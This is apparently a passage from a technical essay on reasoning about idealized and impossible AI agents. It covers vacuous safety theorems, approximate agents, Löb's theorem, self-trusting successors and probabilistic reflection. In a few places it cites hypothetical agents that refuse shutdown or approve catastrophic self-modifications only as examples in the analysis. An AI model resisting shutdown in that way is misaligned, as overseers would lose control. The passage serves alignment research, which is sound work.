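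Williamson also points out that mathematicians often state a reductio in counterfactual terms, as in "if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite". Anyone who says that logic can fail in impossible worlds seems unable to justify such statements. Berto and colleagues answer that context determines which facts we hold fixed, and that in a mathematical proof we hold the rules of arithmetic fixed. Williamson objects that such appeals to context could be used to reject almost any valid argument.

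Jenny's argument against vacuism relies on mathematical practice rather than intuition. Textbooks introduce reducibility through the question of what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem would count as reducible to every other, and the theory of relative computability would have no subject matter. Jenny grants that the oracle definition picks out the same relation as the counterfactual, but argues that mathematicians understand the counterfactual first and use it to judge whether the definition is adequate. A vacuist can reply that the counterfactual is just a loose way of introducing the definition. The theorems about oracles are the same on either view, so we can judge a result about an uncomputable agent without settling this dispute.

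Jenny's own theory is a compromise. He represents worlds by sets of problems that count as decidable in them. In the nearest worlds where validity is decidable, the halting problem is decidable too, but arithmetical truth is not. Ordinary logic holds in all of these worlds, so no contradiction is true, and counterfactuals that begin with a contradiction remain vacuously true. A claim about an agent that decides the halting problem can therefore be false on this theory, but a claim about an agent that both presses a button and doesn't press it cannot. Williamson thinks this kind of compromise is unstable, because the examples that seem to refute vacuism also include logical contradictions.

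If the vacuists are right, it is true both that an impossible agent would shut down on request and that it would refuse to, so neither statement is a reason to feel safe or worried. Williamson stresses, however, that a vacuous truth can be informative, and that we can't use it in a proof just because it is true. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it, because nobody could have known it was true without first proving the theorem. If a trustworthy person tells us that an agent of a certain kind would make 2 + 2 equal 5, we learn that no such agent can exist.

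If the nonvacuists are right, it may be true that the impossible agent would shut down and false that it would refuse. But we can no longer prove which it would do. In Berto and colleagues' basic theory, even if the agent would receive a request and would obey every request, it doesn't follow that it would obey this one. Proofs are made of such steps. We can restore them by holding the rules of logic fixed, as in a reductio, but for Audere's agent we can then again derive both a preference for NS over SN and its opposite. If we instead suspend some of the rules, the answer depends on which ones we suspend, and the definition doesn't specify which.

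A researcher can't make a vacuous safety theorem substantial by adopting nonvacuism. To defend "such an agent would shut down" as a substantial claim, the researcher would have to say which parts of the definition matter and which condition to give up when they conflict. It is then simpler to drop that condition and prove an ordinary theorem about the agents that meet the others.

*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* proposes that when counterpossibles are not vacuous, we read them *epistemically*, as claims that depend on what we know. On this reading, "If some agent meets these conditions, it will shut down" can be reasonable to say while nobody knows whether any agent meets them, but it is no longer reassuring once someone proves that none does.

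### Studying agents that nobody can build

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have defended the study of agents that would need impossible amounts of computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, a page on the reference site Arbital, illustrates this approach mainly with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. The search is finite because the game is a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no computer could complete it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas.

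Knowing what a perfect chess player would compute was progress. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the hidden person, but he reasoned that no machine could play chess because, unlike the steps of a calculation, chess moves don't follow necessarily from the moves before them. Poe didn't have the idea of searching through possible moves. According to the Arbital page, someone who can't write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand what the task involves. The page also describes AIXI as a landmark because it was the first completely specified agent of its kind, which made it possible to show precisely how its goals could differ from ours.

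A common objection is that such work can leave out the hard part of a problem, and that the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody can run the program. The Arbital page describes two ways this happens. One is to make an assumption that removes the difficulty. Suppose we want an agent that can create a successor with the same goals, which can do the same in turn, and so on. A researcher might assume that each agent can simulate its successor exactly and check what it will do. But each agent must then be larger than its successor, so an agent of a million bits can start a chain of fewer than a million successors. No agent of finite size can approve only successors it can simulate and also allow for an endless line of them.

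The other way is to give the hard part a name and leave it undefined. AIXI receives observations and takes actions, but nothing it does can damage or alter its own workings. A researcher could define an agent without this protection as one that maximizes its expected reward plus a term for the effects of its actions on its own hardware. Unless the researcher says how to calculate that term, the formula doesn't specify an agent, so we can't yet ask whether the definition is satisfiable.

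The Arbital page recommends asking for a program that would run on an impossibly large computer, with no undefined parts. When a solution seems too easy, the researcher should add what it leaves out as a new requirement. For the chain of successors, the new requirement is that an agent can approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. Researchers then considered agents that search for logical proofs about their successors. These agents were still far from realistic, but nobody knew how to make even these work, so the simplified problem still contained at least one real difficulty.

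The case for unbounded analysis is strong when an agent is merely uncomputable or too slow. Shannon's perfect player is a program, and AIXI is a well-defined policy, so theorems about them have content. The chess example doesn't justify analyzing a contradictory agent. Trying to write the agent as a program would usually reveal the contradiction, at least if the researcher tests it on the right problem. Anyone who tried to program Audere's agent would get stuck at the courier's four actions, however much computing power they had. A researcher who only lists conditions and proves theorems from them hasn't yet done what defenders of unbounded analysis recommend.

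The objection that a definition leaves out the hard part of designing an agent applies even when some agent meets the definition. AIXI meets its definition, but that doesn't tell us how to design an agent whose actions could destroy it, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head.

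## When conclusions carry over to approximate agents

A program on real hardware will usually fail to meet at least one condition of a definition like AIXI's, so a theorem about agents that meet every condition exactly does not directly apply to it. An *approximate agent* meets each condition up to a stated error, for instance by coming within 0.01 of the highest possible value. Only some conclusions about ideal agents also hold for approximate ones. Approximate agents sometimes exist even when no ideal agent does.

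### Two results for compact spaces

Imagine an agent that makes a single choice. It presses a button with probability p and otherwise waits, so its policy is a number from 0 to 1. Two general results depend on three properties, which this agent can illustrate:

- A space of policies is *compact* if every infinite sequence of policies in it has a subsequence that approaches a limit in the space. The numbers from 0 to 1 are compact if we include both ends. Without the ends they are not, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … approaches only 1. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … aren't compact either.
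- A condition is *closed* if, whenever a sequence of policies approaches a limit and their errors shrink to 0, the limit meets the condition exactly. "Presses with probability at least ½" is closed. "Presses with probability above ½" is not, because 0.6, 0.51, 0.501, … all meet it and their limit, ½, does not.
- A conclusion is *stable* if, whenever it is true of a policy, it is also true of every policy close enough to that one. "Presses with probability below 0.6" is stable. If p is 0.55, any change smaller than 0.05 leaves it true. "Presses with probability exactly ½" is not stable.

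**First result.** Suppose the space is compact and every condition is closed. If approximate agents exist for every positive error, an exact agent exists.

To prove this, choose for each positive whole number n a policy that misses every condition by at most 1/n. Because the space is compact, some subsequence of these policies converges to a limit. The errors along the subsequence shrink to 0 and the conditions are closed, so the limit meets every condition.

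It follows that if no exact agent exists, there is some positive tolerance at which no approximate agent exists either. In Audere's courier problem, for example, an agent can rank or fail to rank the four actions in only finitely many ways, and a finite space is always compact. The contradiction therefore had to persist at some positive tolerance, and as calculated earlier, it persists at every tolerance below 0.1.

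The second result uses the same assumptions. If a stable conclusion is true of every exact agent, there is a positive error threshold below which it is also true of every approximate agent.

Suppose there were no such error. Then for each n we could choose a policy that misses every condition by at most 1/n and violates the conclusion. As before, a subsequence of these policies approaches a limit that meets every condition, so the conclusion is true of the limit. By stability, it is also true of all policies close enough to the limit, including the later ones in the subsequence. This is a contradiction, because we chose those policies to violate the conclusion.

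The first result is a special case of the second. The conclusion "the agent both presses and doesn't press" is stable, since it is true of no policy. If there are no exact agents, it is also vacuously true of all of them. By the second result, it must then be true of every close enough approximate agent, so there can't be any. In a compact space with closed conditions, a theorem about a contradictory definition therefore remains vacuous when "approximately" is added to each condition, if the permitted error is small.

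Both assumptions are necessary. Suppose an agent must press with probability above ½ and wait with probability at least ½. No agent can do both, but one that presses with probability 0.501 meets the first condition and misses the second by only 0.001. In this example the space is compact, but the first condition isn't closed.

### Stability bounds

Neither proof shows how small the error must be. That requires a *stability bound*, a proved limit on how far a conclusion can fail when the conditions are met only up to a stated error. Suppose an agent must press with probability at least ½ and wait with probability at least ½. If p is its probability of pressing, only p = ½ meets both conditions exactly. An agent that misses each condition by at most ε has p within ε of ½, so the conclusion that p = ½ is off by at most ε.

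Often the conclusion fails by much more. Cullen and colleagues' Neutrality score, from the work on shutdown, reaches its maximum of 1 when an agent is equally likely to choose a short run or a long one. An agent that scores 0.99 can choose the long run with a probability of nearly 56%, and one that scores 0.9999 can choose it with a probability of 50.6%. The score is almost flat near its maximum, so dividing its distance from 1 by 100 divides the probability's distance from 50% by only about 10.

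A stability bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. Nayebi's bound for ten rounds of the off-switch game, for example, multiplies the error by more than a billion. Anyone judging a theorem about ideal agents should therefore evaluate its bound with numbers for a plausible system, because the claim that approximately optimal agents behave approximately as the theorem describes may hold only for errors smaller than any real system will achieve.

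### A button with no best time to press it

Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing gives 0. As with the agent that scores 1 − 1/n for naming n, no policy is best, because pressing one step later always gives a higher reward. We can still measure each policy's error as 1 minus its reward, since 1 is the value that rewards approach as t grows.

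| Policy | Payoff | Error | Presses eventually | Presses before step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press at step 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| press at step 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| press at step 5,000 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | yes | no |
| never press | 0 | 1 | no | no |

An agent that presses at step 100 or later has an error of at most 0.01. Approximate agents exist for every positive error but an exact one does not, so an assumption of the first result must fail. If never pressing counts as a policy, the space is compact, because policies that press later and later approach the one that never presses. But their errors shrink to 0 while the error of the limit is 1, so the optimality condition isn't closed. If the agent has to press at some step, the sequence has no limit in the space, and the space isn't compact.

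No optimal agent exists in this example, so every claim about one is vacuously true, including "it presses eventually" and "it never presses". "It presses eventually" is also true of every approximate agent with an error below 1. "It presses before step 1,000" is true of only some agents with an error of at most 0.01, and of none with an error below 1/999, even though a proof about optimal agents would support it as well as any other claim.

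The first claim needs a small correction if the agent can randomize. Its expected payoff can't exceed its probability of ever pressing, so an agent with an error of at most ε eventually presses with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a stability bound for a definition that no agent meets exactly, and we obtain it by reasoning only about approximate agents.

The philosopher John Pollock published a version of this puzzle in 1983. As Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) tells it, ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Someone who waits whenever the wine will be better tomorrow never drinks it. Each delay is an improvement, but never drinking the wine is worse than opening the bottle on almost any day.

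Someone who picks a day at the start and keeps to it avoids this, as does someone who stops waiting once the next improvement is small enough. In the button problem, waiting from step t to step t + 1 gains 1/(t(t + 1)). An agent that presses as soon as this gain falls below 0.0001 presses at step 100, for a payoff of 0.99. It never passes up a gain of more than 0.0001 on the next step, but the infinitely many small gains it gives up add up to 0.01.

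### How discounting restores a best policy

Optimal policies exist in a large class of problems. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that the sets of possible actions and percepts (observation-reward pairs) are finite. They cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that every environment in their class then has an optimal policy.

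If two policies act identically for the first k steps, their expected rewards over those steps are equal. Later rewards carry a share Γ<sub>k+1</sub>/Γ<sub>1</sub> of the total weight, so the policies' values differ by at most that share. With weights 0.9<sup>t</sup>, the share is 0.9<sup>k</sup>, which falls below 0.01 at k = 44. This is another stability bound, and it makes optimality a closed condition. If a sequence of policies approaches a limit and their errors shrink to 0, the limit agrees with later policies in the sequence for more and more steps, so its error is also 0.

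The space of deterministic policies is also compact. We can list all finite histories because there are finitely many actions and percepts. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many take the same action after the first history on the list. Among those, infinitely many take the same action after the second history, and so on. The actions we pick out this way form a policy, and a subsequence agrees with it on longer and longer parts of the list. Since policies with arbitrarily small errors always exist, the first result then guarantees an optimal policy.

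We can apply this to the button by treating 1 − 1/t as a reward received at step t, with weight 0.9<sup>t</sup>. Pressing at step 3 is worth 0.486, step 4 is worth 0.492 and step 5 is worth 0.472, so the best policy presses at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best step is 32. As the factor approaches 1, the best step grows without limit, and at 1 there is no best step.

The other assumptions, bounded rewards and finitely many actions, are also needed. Unbounded rewards can grow fast enough to cancel the discounting. For example, a reward of (10/9)<sup>t</sup>(1 − 1/t) at step t, with weight 0.9<sup>t</sup>, has a discounted value of 1 − 1/t, which brings back the original problem. With infinitely many actions, the agent could be asked to name a whole number on its first move, and no choice would be best if larger numbers always earned more.

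Leike and Hutter use the bound on values to prove a negative result about AIXI. If rewards after step k carry less than ε of the total weight, a dogmatic prior only has to make AIXI copy a computable policy for the first k steps to bring AIXI's initial value within ε of that policy's in every environment.

The bound applies to value at the start, not to asymptotic optimality. A policy that copies Inq for a million steps and then repeats one action forever has almost the same initial value as Inq under ordinary discounting, but it is not asymptotically optimal. In the simplest environment of Lattimore and Hutter's proof, where up gives reward ½ and down gives 0, a policy that plays down for n steps and then always plays up is strongly optimal for every n. As n grows, these policies approach one that always plays down, which is not strongly optimal. The set of strongly optimal policies is therefore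 not closed, and we can't infer from the first result whether policies come close to strong optimality. Answering that question took a separate argument about deterministic policies.

### Limits of properties and limits of systems

Authors sometimes defend an impossible agent as the limiting case of possible ones. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) draws a distinction from the philosophy of physics that helps to assess this defence. For Norton, an *approximation* is an inexact description of the system being studied. An *idealization* is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. If a body falls through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation. The corresponding idealization is a body falling through a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt.

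We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system. Going the other way can fail. Norton shows how with three solids whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches a limit as they grow:

| Solid | Limit of the ratio | Limiting solid | Its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a capsule that gets longer | 2 | infinite cylinder | 2 |
| a sphere that gets larger | 0 | none | – |
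| a sphere stretched in one direction | 3π/4, about 2.36 | infinite cylinder | 2 |

For the capsule, the infinite cylinder is a good idealization. No infinite sphere exists, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance away. The ratio still approaches 0 as spheres get larger. The stretched sphere does have a limit, the infinite cylinder, but using it to estimate the ratio for a long ellipsoid gives an error of about 15%.

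The button example is like the stretched sphere. As the agent presses later, its payoff approaches 1, but its policy approaches never pressing, which has a payoff of 0. If the agent must press at some step, the example is like the growing sphere, because the payoffs still have a limit but there is no limiting policy. In both versions, "late pressers get a payoff of almost 1" is a sound approximation, even though no ideal agent exists.

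An infinite physical system can lack properties that all its finite versions have. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs. Any finite row conserves energy, and its present state determines its future. An infinite row obeying the same laws can start to move spontaneously, which violates both principles. Physicists respond by adding conditions to the infinite system until it behaves like the finite ones. Norton concludes that the finite systems set the standard, since we correct the infinite system whenever the two differ.

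We could fix the button example in the same way, by adding a fictional policy, "press at infinity", and stipulating that it yields 1. The policy space would then be compact and contain a best policy. But the new policy presses at no actual step, so a theorem about *when* the best policy presses would be about our stipulation. Norton gives a similar warning about adding a point at zero to a diagram of all spheres arranged by curvature. We may assign the limits of the spheres' properties to that point, but it does not represent a sphere with a centre and an inside.

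Norton also argues that when the limiting system does agree with the limits of the properties, we don't need that system, because we had to work out those limits to check that it agreed. That seems too strict for research on agents. A theorem about AIXI can be far easier to prove than one about a sequence of programs, and it may suggest what to prove about the programs. But the author still has to show, as Norton requires, that the programs share the property.

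### When meeting more conditions makes things worse

When a designer can't meet every condition of a definition, meeting as many as possible may not give the best result. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a well-known result of this kind in economics in 1956, the theorem of the second best. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, the best outcome still available generally requires departing from the others too. For example, a monopoly usually sells less than an efficient market would. If its factory pollutes the air, breaking up the monopoly meets one more condition for efficiency, but it also raises output, and the harm from the extra pollution may exceed the benefit of lower prices.

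The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose an ideal agent estimates harm accurately and weighs harm and benefit equally. It is offered three tasks, each with a benefit of 6, that would cause harms of 2, 8 and 11. It accepts only the first, for a net benefit of 4. Now suppose training has produced an agent that always estimates harm at half its true value.

- If it gives harm and benefit equal weight, it estimates harms of 1, 4 and 5.5, accepts all three tasks and achieves 18 − 21 = −3.
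- If it gives harm double weight, it accepts only the first task and achieves 4.

The first agent violates one condition and the second violates both, yet the second does exactly as well as the ideal agent.

This does not conflict with the second compactness result, which concerns agents that come close to meeting *every* condition. Here one error is large, so the number of conditions an agent meets is a poor measure of how close it is to an ideal. If the estimates were only 5% too low, an agent with equal weights would accept a task with a benefit of 6 only if its true harm were below 6/0.95, or about 6.32, and it could lose at most 0.32 on any task.

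This matters most after someone has removed a contradiction by dropping a condition. The remaining conditions were desirable as parts of a set that no agent can satisfy, so each needs a new defence. Suppose a designer drops obedience to the shutdown button but keeps task pursuit. If the programmers made a mistake in U<sub>N</sub>, their description of the task, an agent that pursues it more effectively does more damage before anyone can intervene.

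### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

Some surprising results about unlimited agents also hold for limited ones. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved this for programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code.

Earlier research described agents that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Those agents could find proofs of any length, so no computer could run them. Critch's FairBot<sub>k</sub> searches only for proofs of up to about k characters. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot<sub>k</sub>, because there is no proof that a defector cooperates.

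Two copies of FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Defection seems to follow because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate first, so both searches should run out.

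The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs. For FairBot it runs roughly as follows, where g(k) is a length much smaller than k and much larger than the number of digits in k:

1. By its code, FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates with its copy if there is a proof of this with at most k characters.
2. We can write a sentence ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates with its copy".
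3. Suppose ψ(k) does have such a proof. The system can verify that proof and combine it with ψ(k) to prove that FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates. For large k this takes fewer than k characters, so by step 1 FairBot<sub>k</sub> does cooperate.
4. Step 3 establishes exactly what ψ(k) asserts. It is a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k.
5. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, we only need to add a few lines that contain the number k. For large k, the result is shorter than g(k).
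6. So the supposition in step 3 is true, and FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates.

The argument works because a number is far larger than the count of characters needed to write it. One million has 20 binary digits, and doubling it adds one digit but doubles the permitted length of a proof. The permitted length therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof the search has to find.

To establish these results, Critch had to count the characters that each step requires, rather than infer the results from the theorem about unlimited agents. The count includes the characters needed for the system to check its own proofs, a number he expected to be roughly proportional to the length of those proofs. He thought other results about unlimited agents of this type would probably have bounded versions too, but each would need its own count.

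The result also covers programs that aren't copies of each other. Critch compares FairBot with an older program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. A single added comment makes that program defect. Two agents of Critch's type can have different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and each limit includes an allowance for the length of the opponent's program. If checking proofs takes as little work as Critch expects, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² characters is enough for a program of length ℓ. For a 1,000-character program, that is about 6 million characters.

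Critch gives no figure for how large the limit k must be. If k is too small for any proof, both programs defect. The theorem guarantees cooperation for every k above some threshold, but not that a particular computer can reach that threshold.

### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on agents that explore until they are destroyed, contrast this with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution. Methods that assume Gaussian noise often fail only marginally when the real noise is different, whereas methods that assume every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically when one isn't, because they ignore the possibility of catastrophe.

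A calculation shows the difference. Suppose an agent averages 100 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. If the real figure for each reading is 1.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.11. (The word "often" is needed, because with some kinds of noise extreme readings are so common that averaging does not help.)

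Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step, except in a trap, where it earns 0. It explores on one step in a hundred, and one exploration in a million leads into the trap, so its probability of falling in is 10<sup>−8</sup> per step. In the long run, the agent spends a fraction a/(a + b) of its time in the trap, where a is this probability and b is the probability of escaping at each step in the trap.

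| Chance of escape per step | Long-run share of time in the trap |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.001% |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 99.99% |
| 0 | 100% |

The first two environments are recoverable and the third isn't, but the second and third differ by a probability of only one in a trillion and are equally bad in practice. A guarantee for all recoverable environments therefore has little practical use unless it depends on how long recovery takes. The assumption can be harmless over a short period, since the agent has only about a 0.01% chance of falling into the trap in its first 10,000 steps.

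Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that research under simplifying assumptions often leads to methods that work without them. They fear that this assumption has instead misled the field about how to explore safely. Mentee, their agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, does not rely on this assumption. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both the existing asymptotically optimal agents and its own mentor, which the researchers had deliberately made weak.

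## A relaxed definition that can be met but loses a conclusion

An agent that improves itself has to decide whether to trust its next version. It usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it has to rely on the successor's reasoning. A natural definition of an ideal self-improving agent therefore requires it to accept whatever a successor with the same standards of proof has proved. No agent that reasons from a consistent theory of arithmetic can meet this definition. In 2013, after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, four researchers proposed replacing proofs with probabilities and relaxing what the agent must know about itself. A reasoner that meets their relaxed definition exists, but it can put off an important task forever because it is certain a successor will do it.

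### Löb's theorem

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. T can make statements about its own proofs, because numbers can encode them. To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove this for every sentence φ:

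If T proves φ, then φ.

Löb's theorem is that T can prove this only for those sentences φ that it also proves outright. To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and consider a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

ψ: If T proves ψ, then φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it can also verify that proof, so it proves "T proves ψ". From this and ψ, it proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
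3. T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ", by assumption. Combining the two, it proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it proves φ, by step 1.

Critch's cooperating programs rely on a version of this argument with a limit on the length of proofs. If φ is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" amounts to "T is consistent". A consistent theory doesn't prove that 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), and therefore can't prove its own soundness.

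### An agent that checks its successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies what this means for an agent that can rewrite itself. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that its designers don't fully trust. After each observation, the suggester may propose an action together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise uses the fallback. If T is sound, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback.

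Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose fallback is at least as good as the agent's own. The successor will either use its fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that the replacement is safe, the agent needs to prove in T that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it already proves, for every possible action, that the action is at least as good as the fallback.

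If a theory includes the assumption that whatever it proves is true, it is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that each action is worse than the fallback. The agent's safety check still approves any action the suggester proposes, however catastrophic. The approval rests on the same kind of vacuous proof as the claim that every agent meeting a contradictory definition is safe, but here a working program acts on it.

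By contrast, an agent based on standard set theory, which is presumably consistent, can't use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with describing this difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, in work on "tiling" agents, which approve successors of their own kind.

One way around the obstacle is to use a weaker theory after each rewrite. Let T<sub>0</sub> be standard set theory, and let each T<sub>n+1</sub> be T<sub>n</sub> plus the axioms that whatever T<sub>n</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>6</sub>, and so on down to T<sub>0</sub>. After seven rewrites, the argument can't justify an eighth. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this satisfactory.

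### The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle also prevents a serious mistake. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything unchanged and face the same choice again. If it trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

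Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Their agent presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is as good. When it reasons from standard set theory, it can't prove this, so it presses immediately. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

An endless sequence of different theories, each proving the next one sound, doesn't avoid the problem. A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky wrote up after a workshop in December 2013, shows that if all the theories in such a sequence extend ordinary arithmetic, they have only *nonstandard models*. A model is a structure in which the axioms hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

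To illustrate the theorem with the button, suppose agent n uses theory T<sub>n</sub> and presses the button unless T<sub>n</sub> proves that a later agent will. T<sub>n</sub> proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof in T<sub>n+1</sub> that someone after it will press. T<sub>n</sub> also proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is sound, so it proves that a later agent will press in either case. Agent n therefore waits. Every agent does the same, so nobody presses the button, although every theory in the sequence proves that somebody will. In a nonstandard model, the press happens at one of the extra "numbers", after every step that any agent could reach.

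These theories can be consistent, so checking them for contradictions would not reveal a problem. Their axioms have models, but none in which the step numbers are the ordinary whole numbers.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a solution in 2013, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) includes part of their argument. Alfred Tarski had shown that an expressive language can't contain its own definition of truth, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Most logicians respond by defining truth for one language in a richer one. Others allow some sentences to be neither true nor false, but the language then can't express which ones, and they include many useful statements about the language itself. Christiano and colleagues showed that a language can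 contain its own *probability* function.

Their reasoner assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language that includes a symbol for P. It must be *coherent*, which means it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from its axioms, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and χ) + P(φ and not χ) for all φ and χ.

Suppose we also require exact self-knowledge, meaning that the reasoner is certain of every true statement that P(φ) equals, exceeds or is less than some fraction. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1".

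- If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that it is less than 1. That is what G says, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- If P(G) equals 1, the reasoner is certain of G, and so certain that P(G) is less than 1. It is also certain that P(G) equals 1. A coherent reasoner can't be certain of both.

No reasoner meets this definition, so Christiano and colleagues relaxed it by requiring knowledge only of strict inequalities. Their *probabilistic reflection principle* is that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

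if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The first case above remains impossible. If P(G) were less than 1, we could take a = −1 and b = 1, and the reasoner would be certain that P(G) is less than 1. So P(G) must equal 1. The second case is now possible, because the reasoner only has to be certain that P(G) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, between 0.99 and 1.01, and so on, not that it is exactly 1. It can believe all of this and also that P(G) is less than 1, if it thinks P(G) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction.

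The strict inequalities are essential. A reader's comment on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* quotes a version of the principle with ≤ instead of < in the first half. If a = b = 1 and φ is "0 = 0", which has probability 1, this version requires the reasoner to be certain that P(φ) is both above and below 1, so no coherent reasoner could satisfy it.

### Why a fixed-point theorem applies

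We can prove that a reasoner of the relaxed kind exists using Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which was later generalized to infinite-dimensional spaces. If a rule f assigns to each point a *set* of points, then under certain conditions some point belongs to the set f assigns to it.

Here the points are the coherent probability assignments. For each assignment P, let f(P) contain every assignment Q that is right about P as far as strict inequalities go. In other words, whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q gives probability 1 to the sentence that expresses this. An assignment that belongs to its own set is right about itself in this sense, so it satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem requires four things:

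1. The space of coherent assignments is compact and contains the average of any two of its members. This follows from the definition of coherence, which uses only equations.
2. f(P) is never empty. Take any model of the axioms, let the probability symbol stand for P, and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is true there. This Q knows P exactly.
3. f(P) contains the average of any two of its members. If both are certain of a sentence, so is their average.
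4. If P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, … approach P, and members Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub>, … of their sets approach Q, then Q belongs to f(P). If a < P(φ) < b, the same is true of P<sub>n</sub>(φ) for all large n. Those Q<sub>n</sub> are certain of it, so their limit is too.

Exact self-knowledge fails the fourth requirement because, unlike the relaxed principle, it isn't a closed condition. Suppose P<sub>n</sub>(φ) = 1 − 1/n, so that each Q<sub>n</sub> is certain that the probability of φ is less than 1. In the limit the probability equals 1, but Q is still certain that it is less than 1.

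This proves that the relaxed definition is satisfiable, but it gives no method for calculating the reasoner's probabilities.

### What the relaxed principle loses

The reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities are still very accurate. If it gives any positive probability to "P(φ) is at least a and at most b", that sentence is true, because otherwise the reasoner would be certain that P(φ) lies outside the range. But it can be certain of something false. It gives G a probability of 1, and G is true exactly when this probability is less than 1. The reasoner would therefore value a ticket that pays $1 if G is true at the full dollar, although the ticket is worthless.

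Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) connects it with the Kaplan–Montague paradox, an older result about truth. The paradox uses two principles, here restated for certainty:

- *Factivity*: if the reasoner is certain of a sentence, the sentence is true.
- *Necessitation*: once we have proved a sentence, we may conclude that the reasoner is certain of it.

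Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1", and suppose P(G) = 1. By Factivity, G is true, so P(G) is less than 1, which contradicts the supposition. This proves that P(G) is less than 1, which is G itself. By Necessitation, P(G) = 1, which contradicts what was just proved. Theories of truth fall into two families, depending on which of the two principles they reject. Christiano and colleagues' reasoner keeps Necessitation for whatever its axioms prove and gives up Factivity.

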